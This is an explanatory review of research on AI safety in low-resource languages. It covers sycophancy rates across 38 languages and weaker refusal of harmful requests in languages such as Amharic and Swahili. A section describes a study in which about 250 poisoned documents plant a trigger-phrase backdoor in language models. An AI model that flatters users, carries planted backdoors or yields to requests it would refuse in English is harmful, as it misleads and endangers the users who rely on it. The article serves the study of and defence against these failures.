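Aziz and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the models answered between 23% and 35% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model can lose marks by answering in the wrong format, so these scores do not prove that the models understood nothing.

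In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili assessed written answers from four open models. The models often repeated themselves or switched to another language mid-answer. One garbled the Amharic script, and another inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. The models wrote much more coherently in English.

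Such errors can be dangerous even if the user asks an innocent question. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. The review covers 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 search results, and identifies uneven language coverage in the general training text as the main obstacle to safety. In one of the studies, later safety training mainly helped the languages that this text already covered well. In another, teaching a model a new language weakened its earlier safety training, even though the new examples were harmless. Adding text in a language may therefore improve a model's fluency without making it safer.

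### Agreeing with the user

A sycophantic model agrees with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 38 languages. They wrote opinions on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and prepared two replies to each, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. They compared the probability the model assigned to each reply, averaged over the reply's tokens (words or pieces of words). The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the agreeing reply was more probable.

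| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The study's low-resource languages include Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the last column includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Aziz and colleagues put Hindi in a middle group and Khmer and Burmese among the low-resource languages, so averages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

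A model that could not tell the two replies apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time. Most of the increases in the table bring the rate closer to 50%, which suggests that the models lost their preference for the better reply rather than developing one for agreement. For Khmer and Lao, however, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics. Random guessing does not explain rates that high, but a model with little training data in a language may also favour whichever reply uses more common words.

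In languages nearly absent from the training data, the models' performance worsened at least as much on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen, the rate was 19.8 percentage points higher in these languages than in high-resource ones on dangerous topics, and 18.2 points higher on neutral topics.

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how models split words. A tokeniser designed mainly for English may keep an English word whole but break a Khmer word into many fragments, which makes the Khmer word's meaning harder to learn. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with more fragments per word tended to have higher sycophancy rates. Sarvam-M, whose tokeniser and training data both suit Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but it cannot separate the effect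 of the tokeniser from that of the extra training data. To do that, researchers would have to train models on the same text with different tokenisers.

### Refusing harmful requests

Safeguards have generally been easier to get past in low-resource languages than in English. Aziz and colleagues gave their three models the same harmful and harmless requests in all 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused 9.8% of the harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they attempted to answer most requests of either kind in those languages.

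The size of the gap depends on the model. Gemma refused 94.5% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 70.3% in low-resource ones, while Qwen refused 85.6% and 28.8%. Another language model classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals and agreed with human judges on 92.5% of 600 examples, which is accurate enough to detect differences this large.

The gap therefore persists in the open models that researchers tested in 2026, most of which came out in 2024 or 2025. None of these evaluations included the largest commercial models, partly because the methods require access to a model's internal values or the exact probabilities it assigns. The results therefore don't show whether the gap persists in the most capable current systems.

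Greater capability may not be enough to close the performance gap between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems that flag harmful messages. The systems had to rank hateful statements without slurs or insults above harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.65 over nine languages, and a version with 8 billion averaged 0.81. In Arabic, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers reached 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure.

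A lack of general text is unlikely to explain Arabic's low score, because Arabic has far more text online than Swahili or Yoruba. A third model, whose safety training included both Arabic and Hindi, scored no higher than the 8-billion-parameter version in either language. Developers designed these models to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech. This may lower their scores in every language, but it does not explain why two languages lag so far behind.

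Sabadin and colleagues found much larger gaps between the best and worst languages than chance would produce, although some gap would arise by chance, as in the earlier tests with many groups. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English and 77.1% of those in romanised Hindi.

Many languages have no suitable test. Lemofouet and colleagues found only a handful of safety tests for African languages, and most multilingual tests are translated from English, so they omit local dangers and can change the meaning of a question. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) avoids translation by using 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts cover 11 subjects, including self-harm, violence and bad health advice. The dataset can be used to measure how safe models are in Albanian, but it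 is not itself evidence of a safety gap. It uses only the standard written language, so a model could do well on it and still misunderstand dialect or slang.

### Failing to recognise harm or failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it but still not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the values the model computes internally to tell them apart. A model that cannot detect the harm needs more training in the language, while one that detects it may need only a small adjustment.

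Aziz and colleagues argue that the models they tested often recognise harm. At each layer, a model turns a request into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, v. If h(x) is the list for a new request x, its harm score is

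s(x) = h(x) · v,

which measures how far the request lies along that direction. When the researchers changed the model's internal values along v, its refusals changed too, so the direction affects refusals and does not merely accompany them.

The scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most combinations of model and language, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But the harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

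The researchers then used a small classifier to judge from the model's internal values whether a request was harmful, and corrected the harm score up or down accordingly. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 54.5%, while refusals of harmless ones barely changed. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the language in question, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. So few examples could hardly have taught the models a new concept of harm, so they must already have had some usable information about it.

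This information may be fairly crude. The harmful and harmless requests were not matched pairs, so a model could separate many of them by topic, for instance by recognising the word for a weapon. The reasons for the remaining failures differed between models. Among the harmful requests that the corrected models still answered, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% for Gemma but had correctly flagged 68% for Qwen.

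Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about African languages. They calculated the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts in English, r₁, and the same difference in another language, r₂. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

(r₁ · r₂) / (r₁ · r₁) × 100%.

A value of 100% means that unsafe prompts in another language move the model's internal values as far in the English direction as unsafe English prompts do. A negative value means that the prompts move them in the opposite direction. Of the 12 combinations of model and language, 11 were below 10%, including six that were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

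Despite these low figures, the models may still have treated safe and unsafe prompts differently. The retained share equals the cosine of the angle between the two differences multiplied by their relative length. Dividing the share by the cosines that Oppong and colleagues report shows that the differences in the African languages were 28% to 60% as long as those in English, but pointed mostly in other directions. Part of that length may reflect topic or chance.

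Oppong and colleagues also suggest that the models understand harmful prompts but don't connect them to refusal. They cite the very similar effects of literal translations and versions adapted to local culture, with cosines of at least 0.95. But they measured both versions against the same safe prompts, which makes the results look more alike, and the two versions could have similar effects even if the model recognised neither as harmful. Mistral's fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request is better evidence, since the model had evidently understood what the user wanted.

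### Whether the two results can be reconciled

A model's scores in another language can retain little of the English signal and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that harmless requests average 0 in every language, harmful requests in English average 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. In another language, harmful requests average only 1, or 10% of the English signal. If scores in that language have a standard deviation of 0.5, a harmful request will outscore a harmless one 92% of the time, but practically none will reach 6. The findings of both papers could then be true of the same model. If the standard deviation is 2, a harmful request will outscore a harmless one only 64% of the time, and the model does represent harm poorly in that language.

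The negative values are harder to explain, because they mean harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Both papers tested Llama and Qwen 2.5 models in Swahili and Amharic.

| Model and language | Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | Refused after correction with 32 examples of each kind | English signal retained (Oppong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 53.7% | 27.3% |
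| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | 32.3% | −7.4% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.9% | 56.6% | −1.1% |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 32.2% | −1.2% |

Differences in method may account for the conflict. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages to find their direction, while Oppong and colleagues used only English. Aziz and colleagues also measured at the layer where the direction most influenced refusals, which in Llama came well before the layer Oppong and colleagues used for their main figures. The two groups also used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues warn that the models break Amharic words into so many fragments that this may distort the measurements.

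The correction experiment is the stronger evidence because it changed the models' behaviour instead of only describing their internal values. It supports the view that these models often encode some information about harm without using it to refuse. Amharic is a partial exception, because Llama and Qwen answered about two-thirds of the harmful requests even with examples in Amharic. Poor recognition of harm may therefore be a larger part of the problem in that language. Researchers could test this by applying both measures to the same matched prompts at the same layers.

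### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Since language models learn from public web pages, an attacker can try to poison them by publishing text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text this takes. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents created a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

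The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The larger models also trained on more clean text, as is usual, so the 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

Smaller experiments produced the same pattern. In one, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. In another, the researchers poisoned the examples used to fine-tune a finished model, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add later, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful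 behaviour.

Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents applies to attacks that use a trigger phrase, and it does not show that 250 documents can corrupt everything a model writes in a small language. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, which may be why the amount of clean text matters so little. To make a model give wrong answers to ordinary questions in Yoruba, an attacker would have to outweigh the genuine Yoruba text, as in the group poisoning of classifiers, so this kind of attack should take fewer false documents in a small language than in a large one. Souly and colleagues did not test this, since none of their experiments targeted a small language.

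The result suggests that speakers of languages with billions of pages online are no safer from backdoors than speakers of languages with little text online, if the same number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text.

### Errors that nobody planted

Text in a small language can also become unreliable without an attacker. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost all of it. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained such text. By comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker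 could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Machine translation is worst where the fewest people can check it. According to the University of Edinburgh, translations between a few large languages, such as English and Spanish, are often flawless, while those between many other languages often contain serious errors. These errors can be factual as well as grammatical. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some AI translations swapped an article's sources or added unsourced sentences, and that Wikipedia's editors restricted several paid translators as a result.

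Developers train language models and translation tools on Wikipedia, so errors in its articles can end up in the training data of later systems. Suppose a translation tool always uses the wrong word for a common illness, and half the articles that mention the illness are machine translations. The training data will then contain the wrong word as often as the right one. People may use a model trained on this data to write more articles that repeat the mistake. In English, the same number of bad articles would be a tiny share of the total, because there are millions of good ones.

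The reports document the errors in Wikipedia but not their effect on models. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the machine-translated articles. The closest available evidence comes from a Hindi study described in Lemofouet and colleagues' review. Researchers machine-translated examples of good and bad chatbot answers, then used an automatic quality check to filter out poor translations. A model trained on 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as one trained on 200,000 unfiltered ones.
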